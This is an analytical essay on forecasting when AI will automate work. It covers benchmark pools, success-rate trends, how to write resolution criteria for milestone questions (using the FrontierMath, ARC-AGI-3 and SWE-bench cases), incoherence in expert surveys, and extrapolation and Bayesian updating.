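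For freelance projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, a milestone based on project length could be meaningless. If a model succeeds on 16% of projects at every length, there is no length at which it succeeds on half. A milestone for this pool should state a share of all the projects. Restricting it to short projects wouldn't make it easier to reach.

When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, as in the O\*NET study, it is better to forecast the success rate at a fixed task length rather than the time horizon. Suppose an improved model succeeds on 62% of one-hour tasks, up from 50%. With METR's slope, its time horizon grows from one hour to about three. With the O\*NET slope, it grows to about 65 hours. A headline about the 65-hour horizon would make the improvement sound enormous, although the model is only modestly better on a typical task.

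For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer success rates to doubling times, though they report both. Their estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 3.8 months in the first version of the study to 2.7 months in the second. The yearly gain in success rates changed little, from 8–11 percentage points to 7.9–10.

The required success rate also matters more when the curve is flat, so a milestone for "tasks of an hour or more" means very little without one. In the study's estimates, the best models of spring 2024 succeeded on 60% of tasks that took an hour and a half. But the task length at which the best models succeeded 80% of the time never rose above about five minutes, even by late 2025.

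Gradual improvement across many tasks makes the date of a milestone harder to pin down. If the success rate rises by about nine percentage points a year, an error of five points in the measured rate moves the date by nearly seven months. The researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% on most tasks in their pool by 2030, at minimally sufficient quality. They regard this as a fast scenario because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace.

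### High scores and small economic effects

In February 2026, Epoch AI described AI's effects on the economy as still "muted", though one might expect to see them if AI matches experts on GDPval. Figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published that August, show that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question. Using AI for something is a much weaker condition than handing it whole tasks.

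One reading is that the capability is real but adoption is slow, so a high score is an early sign of later changes. Mertens and colleagues say their success rates don't translate directly into automation, partly because of the cost of putting AI to work, especially in small firms. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, it pointed out that the internet and smartphones took more than a decade to go from invention to widespread use.

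The other interpretation is that the tests overstate how useful the models are. Besides the preference for tasks that are easy to grade, Hong and colleagues give two reasons for this. Benchmarks often compare a model with earlier models instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* adds that models tend to do best on tasks where they can check their own progress, and that benchmarks contain too many of these tasks because they are also convenient for testers. The post's evidence for this is partly anecdotal, but the claim is consistent with Epoch's results, in which models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that calls for judgment.

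Tests can also understate what AI can do. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives the example of an agent that could do a task but fails because a website requires proof that it is human. The essay recommends adding long trials in real settings, such as one in which Claude agents built a compiler (a program that turns code into a form a computer can run) and used it on the core of the Linux operating system. These trials are much closer to real work, but each is a single project, so they can't provide the share that a milestone needs.

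If slow adoption were the whole explanation, people who already use AI should be producing far more, so evidence from them can help separate the two readings. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). These programmers had adopted AI, so slow adoption can't explain the difference between the two figures.

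Besides tests that overstate what AI can do, another possible explanation remains: the rest of the work may hold programmers back. If writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole release takes 77% as long as before. Releases then rise by 30%, even if all the AI's code is good. It is harder to explain this way why downloads did not rise. Many of the extra releases may have been of little value, or people may simply want only so much new software.

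Both readings are probably partly right, but Epoch's results make it more likely that the tests overstate what AI can do than the GDPval score alone would suggest. If an output meets 65% of the requirements, somebody still has to find and fix the rest, and a firm can reasonably decline to use it. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effects to grow as AI meets the full standard on more tasks. The chart task they removed is a small example. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. An institute that studies AI is probably quicker to do this than most employers.

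## Writing the milestone as a question with a definite answer

An author who has chosen a pool, a weighting and a success bar still has to turn them into a question that somebody can answer when the date comes. The written rules for answering it are the resolution criteria. They are good enough if an optimist and a sceptic about AI would look at the same evidence and give the same answer. Writing them takes six steps:

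1. Name the source of the result and the version of the test.
2. Fix the threshold, the date and the time zone.
3. State which systems count, and with which tools and budget.
4. Name the person or body that decides.
5. Add a fallback in case the source closes or changes.
6. Try the wording on odd cases before anyone makes a forecast.

A step is easy to skip when its answer seems obvious at the time. Three benchmarks that had problems in 2026 show what can go wrong as a result.

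### The source and its version

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A new version followed on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

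Suppose somebody had asked in January 2026 whether an AI would score 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of the year. Of the 50 problems in the old Tier 4, 19 turned out to have errors. If each error made the grader reject a correct answer, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored 62%, and the answer would have been no however good AI became. On the new version, they would score 100%. If the question named only "FrontierMath", nobody could tell which version to use.

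Smaller changes can matter too. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that the team increased the amount of text a model could use tenfold in November 2025. Two months later, it updated several models' scores after finding mistakes in two problems. The criteria should therefore state whether later corrections count, and until what day. This came up only in the comments on *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on questions that users write. Someone asked whether new problems would count, and the person responsible for the ruling replied that only the original ones would.

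Specifying the source includes specifying who runs the test. OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's own test gave 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. OpenAI's figure would meet a 25% threshold, but Epoch AI's would fall well short.

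### Threshold, date and time zone

A threshold needs a rule for scores that land exactly on it. A system that completes exactly half the tasks meets "at least 50%" but needs one more to meet "more than 50%", so people could dispute the result if the wording is unclear.

The deadline can apply to a model's release, its test or the publication of its score. These can be weeks apart. For example, the testing policy of ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, allows it to publish a new model's score up to 30 days after the model's public release. The time zone also matters, because midnight in California is eight in the morning in London, and a release close to the deadline can be on time in one place and late in the other. If the milestone depends on a competition, the organizers may move the date, and Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, included a rule that its closing date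 would move with it.

### Which systems count

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. A model plays through a harness, which is the software that shows it the game and stores what it keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, published on the same day in September 2026:

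| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every developer | Only the notes it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with the developer's own features | Its hidden reasoning as well, with long histories condensed | 99.9% |

On these scores, the answer to "Will an AI score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026?" is yes with the adapter and no with the Standard harness. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, but the adapter is closer to how people use the models. A milestone about what AI can do should probably accept the developer's setup, because it should use the best one available, as long as the author states this in advance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6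 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Outsiders can also build software, called a harness, around somebody else's model. The creator of Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* noticed only after trading had begun that the criteria didn't cover this case, and worried that the winner could simply be the first to submit a harness built for the test.

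Budget limits need the same care. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, yet all twelve results it published for Astra cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. If a question accepted only "results under ARC Prize's official policy", one person could count Astra's scores because ARC Prize published them, and another could reject them because they exceeded the cap.

A question that covers too few systems can also have a correct but misleading answer. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* counted only the winning entry in a competition on an earlier benchmark, and closed with a no on 5 December. The winner had scored between 20% and 30%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was not in the competition, scored 52.9%, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

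### Fixing the meaning of terms

Manifold's question *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* required a model to reach "the human baseline, as evaluated by the creators of the benchmark". ARC Prize first set the baseline for each level at the second-best player's result. It switched to the median player in April 2026 (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026), and one trader left the market because the rules had changed.

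In September ARC Prize wrote that Astra had surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency, because it needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. But Astra's best score was 99.9%, and traders had understood the baseline to be 100%. People could therefore disagree about whether Astra had reached the baseline, depending on which measure they used. The dispute may not matter, since ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

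Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber of Parallel, a small forecasting company, wrote *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) with users of the forecasting site Metaculus to try to prevent disputes like this. Each entry has a definition, with examples and non-examples where possible. Each release has a version number, which authors can include in a question to protect forecasters from later changes to the definitions. Parallel's *Guidelines* say that authors should also mark any word they use in a different sense with the symbol ^, and link to archived copies of web pages in case the originals change.

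The definitions need checking before use. The dictionary counts a job as automatable if a machine can outperform the median employee, with up to six months' training, at no more than 10,000 times the cost. If the employee costs $20 an hour, the machine can cost up to $200,000 an hour. A job could be automatable in this sense for decades before any firm would automate it. Parallel describes the dictionary's latest release, 0.3.0, as not yet stable, and the dictionary's method is currently more useful than its wording.

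### Who decides

SWE-bench Verified uses software tests to decide whether a model has solved each of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model's code must pass the tests, which the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail.

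If all 82 problems were impossible, a good programmer could score at most 83.6%, so a question with a threshold of 90% would wrongly be answered no. The question could also wrongly be answered yes, because a high score might show only that a model had seen the answers. All the models that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included a detail it seems to have remembered from the software's release notes.

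People can also rule on questions that no test result will settle. Parallel set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to do this, and planned for at least five AI researchers to decide by majority vote. The founders gave the example of someone who predicted in 2000 that a program could teach itself to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level by 2020. That person was very probably right about the technology, but no one had bothered to build the program. A council could vote on whether a team that tried would have succeeded. Voting checks feasibility directly, but forecasters then have to predict opinions, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The council's members didn't have to justify their votes, which makes the votes harder to predict. For most task milestones, it is safer to let a test result decide and to use a panel, with written reasons, only for disputes.

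### When the source closes or changes

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A question that relied on OpenAI's reports would have had no source after that. Switching to SWE-bench Pro would change the question, because that benchmark uses different problems. Epoch AI still runs the old benchmark on 484 of its 500 problems, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed".

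A fallback works best as an ordered list: an archived copy of the results, then a second named tester with the same version, then the panel. The last resort is to void the question, so that nobody gains or loses. This can be unfair if the source closed for a reason connected to the answer. Suppose AI takes over all the work on a market and the market shuts down. If the author voids the question, the forecasters who predicted this get no credit. Markets also shut down for other reasons, as Mechanical Turk did, so the panel should look at the evidence before voiding anything.

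Some fallback rules guarantee that a question gets an answer but change what the answer means. One Manifold question is about the year in which ARC Prize will first pay out its Grand Prize, which currently requires a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2. If ARC Prize changes the test or the required score, any payout called the Grand Prize still counts. If the required score were lowered to 60%, a payout would still settle the question but would be a much weaker sign of progress.

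### A bet with agreed criteria

The steps can take a long time, even for specialists. Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues (2020) published a bet in *The AI Bookie* after about a year of work on its terms. Mike Schaekermann and Christopher Homan bet that machine learning would rely less on human-labelled data in 2025 than in 2020, and Lora Aroyo and Praveen Paritosh bet against them.

They soon found that "human-labelled" was hard to define. A doctor who diagnoses cancer from an image is clearly labelling data. High blood pressure is less clear, because the diagnosis follows almost automatically from a number that a machine in a drugstore can measure. They decided to count research papers instead:

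1. Each year, draw 60 papers at random from each of three major conferences.
2. Give each paper to one bettor from each side, who decides whether it uses human-labelled data to train or evaluate a model.
3. If they disagree, they discuss it, and the two "bookies" who oversee the bet rule on what remains. Papers without a consensus drop out.
4. The side that predicted a decrease wins if the share of such papers is lower in 2025 than in 2020 by a statistically significant amount, at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Otherwise the other side wins.

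The last rule is stricter than the headline. With 180 papers a year and a starting share of 70%, the count would have to fall from 126 papers to 111 or fewer, a drop of about eight percentage points. If the true share fell by five points, Schaekermann and Homan would win only about one time in four, despite being right that it fell. The rule helps avoid mistaking chance variation for a real decline, but a forecaster who read only the headline would greatly overestimate their chance of winning.

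The count may also fail to measure how much papers rely on labels, which is what the bet is about. A paper that uses a hundred labels to check a model counts the same as one that uses a million to train it. Reliance on labels could therefore fall a great deal while nearly every paper still used some.

### The crowdsourcing question in full

"AI will do most crowdsourced work by 2028" can be read in several ways. "Will do" suggests adoption, but many people would read it as "can do". "Most" could refer to tasks or to pay, and "by 2028" could mean before that year starts or before it ends. The table gives one version that uses a frozen pool to test feasibility and another that uses market records to measure adoption. Markets A, B and C are placeholders for three real markets that the question writer would name.

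| Clause | Version 1: frozen pool | Version 2: market records |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will a single AI system do at least 50% of the tasks in Pool 1.0? | Will AI systems do at least 50% of the paid work on Markets A, B and C? |
| Source | 1,000 tasks drawn at random from everything posted on the three markets in March 2027, which the tester keeps private | The markets' payment records for October to December 2028 |
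| Exclusions | Surveys, voice recordings and other tasks that need a human respondent | The same |
| Weighting | Every task counts equally | Every task counts by its pay |
| Success bar | Two of three graders judge the result at least as good as a supervised worker's, on one try and without human help | The customer accepted and paid for the result, and an AI system submitted it without a person |
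| Date | The system is on public sale and has finished the test by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2028 | The customer paid by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2028 |
| Systems, tools and budget | Any tools except the pool's answers; the total cost is no higher than the workers' total pay | Any system, public or internal, at any cost |
| Who decides | A named tester, with a panel of five for disputes | A named auditor, with the same panel |
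| Fallback | A second named tester takes over; faulty tasks found by 31 March 2029 drop out; the question is void if more than 100 do | If one market closes, the other two count; if more close or withhold records, the panel rules on the remaining evidence, and voids the question only if it can't tell |

The two versions can have different answers. Suppose the best system does 560 tasks in the frozen pool, so the answer to the first version is yes. Suppose also that the markets pay out $10 million in the last quarter of 2028, of which $2.1 million goes to AI systems, so the answer to the second is no. If workers secretly used AI for another $3.5 million of the work, AI would have done 56% of the work by value, but the records would still show 21%.

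Before opening the question, the author should make up some odd cases and ask two people to rule on them separately. If they disagree, the wording needs another clause. Some cases for the first version:

- Two systems do 400 tasks each, and together they cover 600. The answer is no, because the question requires a single system.
- A laboratory's internal model does 700 tasks in November 2028 and goes on sale in February 2029. The answer is no.
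- A system does 510 tasks, but the tester later finds that 30 tasks were faulty, including 26 of those 510. The score falls to 484 out of 970, just under half, so the answer is no if the tester finds the faults by the end of March and yes otherwise.
- The test stops early, as in Fable 5's incomplete first run on the Remote Labor Index, after the system has done 480 of 900 tasks. The table has no rule for this. Counting every missing task as a failure would be simple, and the answer would be no.

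### Precision and relevance

A precise question can still be about a proxy, such as chess. Parallel's own example of a well-specified forecast is about a superhuman player of the computer game StarCraft that costs less than $10,000 to train.

A vaguer milestone that needs some human judgment can be more informative than a precise one if it is much closer to what the forecaster wants to know. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most crowdsourced work. A precise but badly chosen test gives a yes 70% of the time if AI can do the work and 40% of the time if it can't, so a yes should raise the forecaster's estimate to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or 64%. A yes from a panel that considers the right question but gets it wrong one time in five should raise the estimate to 80%. If the panel were wrong two times in five, a yes would raise it only to 60%, and the precise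 test would be slightly better.

### Several thresholds instead of one

Authors can recover some of the lost information by asking the same question with several thresholds, such as 10%, 25%, 50% and 90%. Two forecasters might give these probabilities:

| AI can do at least | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the tasks | 95% | 60% |
| 25% | 80% | 52% |
| 50% | 45% | 45% |
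| 90% | 5% | 35% |

The first forecast gives a 75% chance that the share will be between 25% and 90%, while the second gives a 75% chance that it will be below 10% or at least 90%. An employer would prepare very differently for the two, but they seem to agree when the question uses only a 50% threshold.

Asking about several thresholds also shows progress earlier. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score passed 10% between October 2025 and mid-2026, while the answer to a question about 50% stayed the same. Using several thresholds also limits the damage when a question leaves out a clause, such as which harness to use. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% both clear 10%, 25% and 50%, so only the answer to the 90% question depends on the harness.

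Readers can also check the probabilities against each other. One copy of Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* split the possible scores into ten ranges, and the probabilities for scores of 50% or more added up to about 26%. A separate question on the same page gave that outcome a 16% probability, so at least one of the two figures was wrong.

The thresholds have to cover a wide enough range. Manifold had to open a second version of its question on FrontierMath scores in 2025, with new ranges, because AI had already exceeded expectations. 90% is a better top threshold than 100%, since a single unusual task could delay reaching 100% for years.

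## Judging a forecast before its date

A well-written question may not have an answer for years, and people have to plan in the meantime. An employer who reads in 2026 that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030 can't wait until 2030 to decide whether to believe it. But she can find out whether anyone could check the forecast, whether it fits the forecaster's other predictions, and how much data it is based on. She can also change her mind as earlier milestones come due.

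### A forecast that nobody can check

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 what share of human tasks AI could already do, and what share it would be able to do in five and ten years. They approached attendees at random and collected 406 email addresses, and 164 people completed the survey. The median answers were 21.5% already, 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

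The five years ended in 2023, but nobody can tell whether the 40% was right. The researchers defined human tasks as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". This partly defines a pool of tasks, since "currently" fixes it in 2018 and "unique" suggests that each kind of task counts once. But the survey didn't list the tasks, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether drafting a lease and drafting a will are one task or two. Epoch AI, in a review of methods for predicting automation, objects that the survey left "automatable" undefined. That is slightly too harsh, because the later questions required AI to match a typical human, but the wording had no rule about cost, reliability or human help.

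Suppose somebody had listed 1,000 kinds of paid task in 2023 and tested AI on all of them. With these invented results, the same technology could make the forecast right, too high or too low:

| Rule | Share AI can do | The forecast of 40% was |
|---|---|---|
| Every kind of task counts equally, at a typical worker's quality | 42% | About right |
| The same, but AI must also be cheaper | 31% | Too high |
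| Tasks count by hours worked | 18% | Too high |
| Every kind counts equally, but the 400 physical ones drop out | 70% | Too low |

Real results allow just as much disagreement about the forecast, since a defender could cite the O\*NET study by Mertens and colleagues and a critic could cite the Remote Labor Index.

The individual answers covered the full range of possible values, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that these answers have "minimal value for quantitative forecasting". The spread was wide even for the share AI could do in 2018, which required no forecasting. Many respondents probably interpreted the question differently from one another, though some may also have known more than others about the AI of the day.

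The survey also included an early check on the forecasters. Respondents gave probabilities for four events due within about three years, such as the arrival of highly automated cars. Most of these questions were still open when the researchers did their analysis, so they looked for answers of 0% or 100%, which are hard to justify for such events. Of the 157 experts, 41 had given at least one such answer. Taking this into account did little to explain their long-term forecasts, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The method is still useful and takes little effort, because answers to a few short-term questions can be graded long before the main forecast's date.

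### Two dates for nearly the same event

Forecasts are coherent if they could all be right together. One rule is that if an event can't happen without a second one, the second must be at least as probable. For example, AI can't do half of a pool of tasks without doing a quarter of it, so a forecaster who gives the half a 40% chance can't coherently give the quarter a 30% chance.

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers seem to break this rule. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do the same for every occupation by 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first.

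A pair of bets shows the problem with holding both views. The respondents' 10% date for occupations was 2037, so their probability for 2047 must have been between 10% and 50%, say 20%. Someone with both views would pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI can do every task by 2047. She would also sell, for $20, a ticket that requires her to pay $100 if AI can do every occupation by then. If both happen, the payouts cancel and she loses $30. She also loses $30 if neither happens, and she loses $130 if AI can do every occupation but not every task.

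No single respondent need have made this mistake. As *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* explains, some participants got the question about tasks and others the one about occupations. The groups had 1,714 and 774 members, and Grace and colleagues assigned them at random, so a gap of 69 years is unlikely to come from a difference in who answered. Besides the possibility that people read the question about occupations as one about adoption, they suggest several explanations:

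- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain much of the gap only if many respondents expected such a disruption.
- Respondents who got the question about occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their final answer back.
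- The word "occupation" may bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does.

A future survey could easily test the second explanation by giving the same warm-up questions to half of the people who answer about tasks and checking whether their dates differ from the other half's. Physical work is a less convincing explanation on its own, because respondents most often named computer and mathematical occupations as the last to be automated, followed by scientific ones.

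Small changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey too. Half of the respondents gave the years in which the probability of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the probability for fixed years. For the milestone about tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second, although the event was the same.

The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) writes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. The fixed years usually ended 50 years out, in 2073, so for many respondents anything about 2116 comes from the fitted curve, not from an answer they gave.

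AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a later survey with the same problem. According to Portfolio, the team questioned researchers in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. The team invited 19,874 people, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The table compares all four rounds. Its date for occupations in the 2016 round comes from a reported wait of 120 years.

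| Year of the answers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap | Second wait divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap has shrunk by almost half since 2022, but this doesn't show that the answers have become more coherent, because both waits have also become shorter. The wait for occupations is now about four times as long as the wait for tasks, compared with less than three times in 2016. Since 2042 and 2098 are answers to nearly the same question, either date is uncertain by decades, even before considering how well AI researchers forecast.

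### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

Many forecasts extend a trend. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% about eight months later. How long it would take to reach 50% depends on the shape of the curve.

**Linear growth** adds the same number of points every month. The score rose by 13.3 points in eight months, or 1.66 a month. At that rate, the remaining 34.2 points would take about 21 months (34.2 / 1.66).

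**Exponential growth** multiplies the score by the same factor every month. The score grew by a factor of 6.32 in eight months, doubling about every three months. To reach 50%, it has to grow by another factor of 3.16, which would take 8 × ln(3.16) / ln(6.32), or about 5 months.

**Logistic growth** follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near 100%. The log-odds of the score rise by the same amount every month. They rose from −3.66 to −1.67, or 0.249 a month. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, so reaching it at that rate would take another 1.67 / 0.249, or about 7 months.

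If the 15.8% belongs to June 2026, the three curves give these forecasts:

| Curve | 50% reached | Months from June 2026 to 90% | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | November 2026 | 8 | 63% |
| Logistic | January 2027 | 16 | 45% |
| Linear | March 2028 | 45 | 26% |

Two points can't show which curve is right, because all three curves pass through both. The exponential curve has to fail eventually, since it would pass 100% after eight months. The logistic curve suits a percentage better, but it assumes that AI will eventually do every project. If AI could never do more than 60% of projects, the logistic curve would take 10 months to reach half instead of 7, and with a limit below 50% it would never reach half. Early scores give almost no information about such a limit.

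A third score helps a little in choosing between the curves. In February 2026, halfway through the period, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 10 of the 240 projects. The exponential curve would have given about 15, the logistic 16 and the linear 22. The margin of error on 10 projects is about six either way, so the exponential and logistic curves are still just possible, but the score counts against the linear one. The three scores come from different setups, though, so they may not be comparable.

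The change of setup affects the forecasts. If the best models of October 2025 would have scored 5% with the software, time and critic that the testers provided in 2026, the models themselves improved more slowly than the published scores did, and the waits become 8 months for exponential growth, 11 for logistic and 25 for linear. Adding a critic raises the score only once, but a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that the testers will keep finding improvements of the same size.

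The linear wait also depends on which projects happened to be chosen. If Fable 5's share on a much larger set of similar projects were 11%, the low end of its margin of error, the wait would be 37 months. If it were 20%, the high end, the wait would be 14 months.

A forecaster could reasonably use these figures to say that the score might reach 50% within a year, but not to name the month. The table's last column is more useful because its predictions can be checked soon. With a margin of about six points, a score from December 2026 could distinguish all three curves if the testers kept the mid-2026 setup.

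### How little the prediction methods agree

Another test is to ask whether a different method gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's review, which covers work up to 2023, sorts the methods for predicting automation into three families:

- **Task features.** Experts or other raters judge whether AI could do certain tasks, or researchers link the abilities a job requires to AI benchmarks. Many studies then extend the ratings to other work with a statistical model, as Duckworth and colleagues did.
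- **Patents.** Researchers look for pairs of verbs and nouns in AI patents and match them with descriptions of tasks. A task counts as exposed if many patents describe something similar.
- **Surveys.** Researchers ask AI experts when machines will be able to do given tasks or occupations.

Epoch AI found little agreement among the methods designed for AI. When it compared their scores for individual occupations, even in the best-matched pair one measure explained only 8% of the variation in the other. The remaining pairs were uncorrelated. Estimates can also depend on whether a study rates tasks or whole occupations. A 2013 study that rated whole occupations put about half of US employment at high risk of automation, while one that looked at the tasks within each job put the figure at 9% across the OECD countries.

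The measures have some connection with real events. One study of job advertisements found that companies exposed to AI hired more AI specialists and fewer people for the exposed roles, and the result held for three measures. But the ratings don't include dates, which only the surveys collect. Most methods also ignore the cost of using AI, and many don't separate doing a task from helping with it. A forecaster who turns "highly exposed" into "automated by 2030" has therefore added the date, and usually the standard for success, without evidence from the rating.

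### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Extending a trend may also miss the most important changes. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters tend to picture future AI as a better and cheaper version of current AI. In 2013, economists expected computers to do well only where programmers could specify the problem in advance, and deep learning proved them wrong. Economists next described AI as a technology for making cheap predictions, shortly before it began to write text and draw pictures. A 2016 table of what AI could do had no entries for programming, mathematics or answering questions.

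Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so a forecast that leaves them out will be far too low. His main example is Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on the economy. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could do tasks that account for 20% of US wages, and 23% of those tasks would be worth automating, which leaves tasks accounting for 4.6% of wages. With a productivity gain of 17.6% on these tasks, output rises by about 0.8% in ten years. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better". However, the 20% describes what models could do around 2023. The calculation doesn't allow for that share to grow, although doubling it would double the gain.

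He accepts that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI already does with some competence. For other tasks, he warns against drawing a straight line through scores near zero, because benchmark scores don't rise linearly. He wrote this in March 2025 and mentioned remote work as an area without a good benchmark. The Remote Labor Index appeared seven months later, and its early scores did rise quickly from near zero.

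Extrapolation can predict abilities that no system has yet if the scale measures progress before the first success. Chess is the standard example. In 1995, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, they correctly predicted that a program would pass him in 1997. The ratings had been rising for 30 years when they drew the line, while a count of matches won against him would still have been zero.

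Forecasters now use METR's time horizon in a similar way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. They extended the growth in task length to the level they thought this would require. The hard part was choosing that level. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, this change brings the milestone forward by about six months. For the Remote Labor Index, where success hardly depends on task length, the Elo ratings would be a better scale to extend.

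Erdil prefers to reason from the resources that produced the human brain. He estimates that evolution needed no more than 10^45 operations to find the brain's learning methods, and takes 10^30 as the upper end of what AI developers have used so far. If success is equally likely at each power of ten in between, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 steps, a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, although he thinks the true figure is higher because developers can make up for worse methods with more computing power. The argument applies even to tasks for which there is no trend, but its result depends on the upper limit, which nobody can measure. If 10^36 operations were enough, the same increase would cover 3 of 6 steps, a 50% chance.

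Forecasters can check each method against the other. If a trend points to 2035 and an argument from resources gives a 10% chance by 2030, the forecaster should leave at least some probability for the earlier date. Trends can also steepen without any new kind of task. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that the "continuation of trend" figures he had published in March 2025 were too slow.

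### How far an early milestone should move a belief

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do most of the tasks in a large, well-defined pool by 2030. She also considers an earlier milestone, such as AI completing half of the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027. She thinks AI has an 80% chance of reaching this milestone if it will be able to do most of the pool by 2030, and a 40% chance if it won't.

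AI can pass the milestone in two ways. The belief is true and AI passes with a probability of 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, and the belief is false and AI passes anyway with a probability of 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. Passing therefore raises the belief to

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28) = 46%

If AI misses the milestone, the two probabilities are 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, and the belief falls to

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.42) = 12.5%

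In this example, a belief that starts at 30% stays below 50% even after AI passes a milestone that sounds dramatic, because AI had a good chance of passing it even if the belief were false. A miss is stronger evidence, since it is three times as likely if the belief is false, while a pass is only twice as likely if the belief is true. These ratios determine how informative a result is. The table applies the same 30% prior to three kinds of milestone.

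| Milestone | Passed if the belief is true | Passed if it is false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 85% | 32% | 12.5% |
| Medium | 80% | 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| Hard | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

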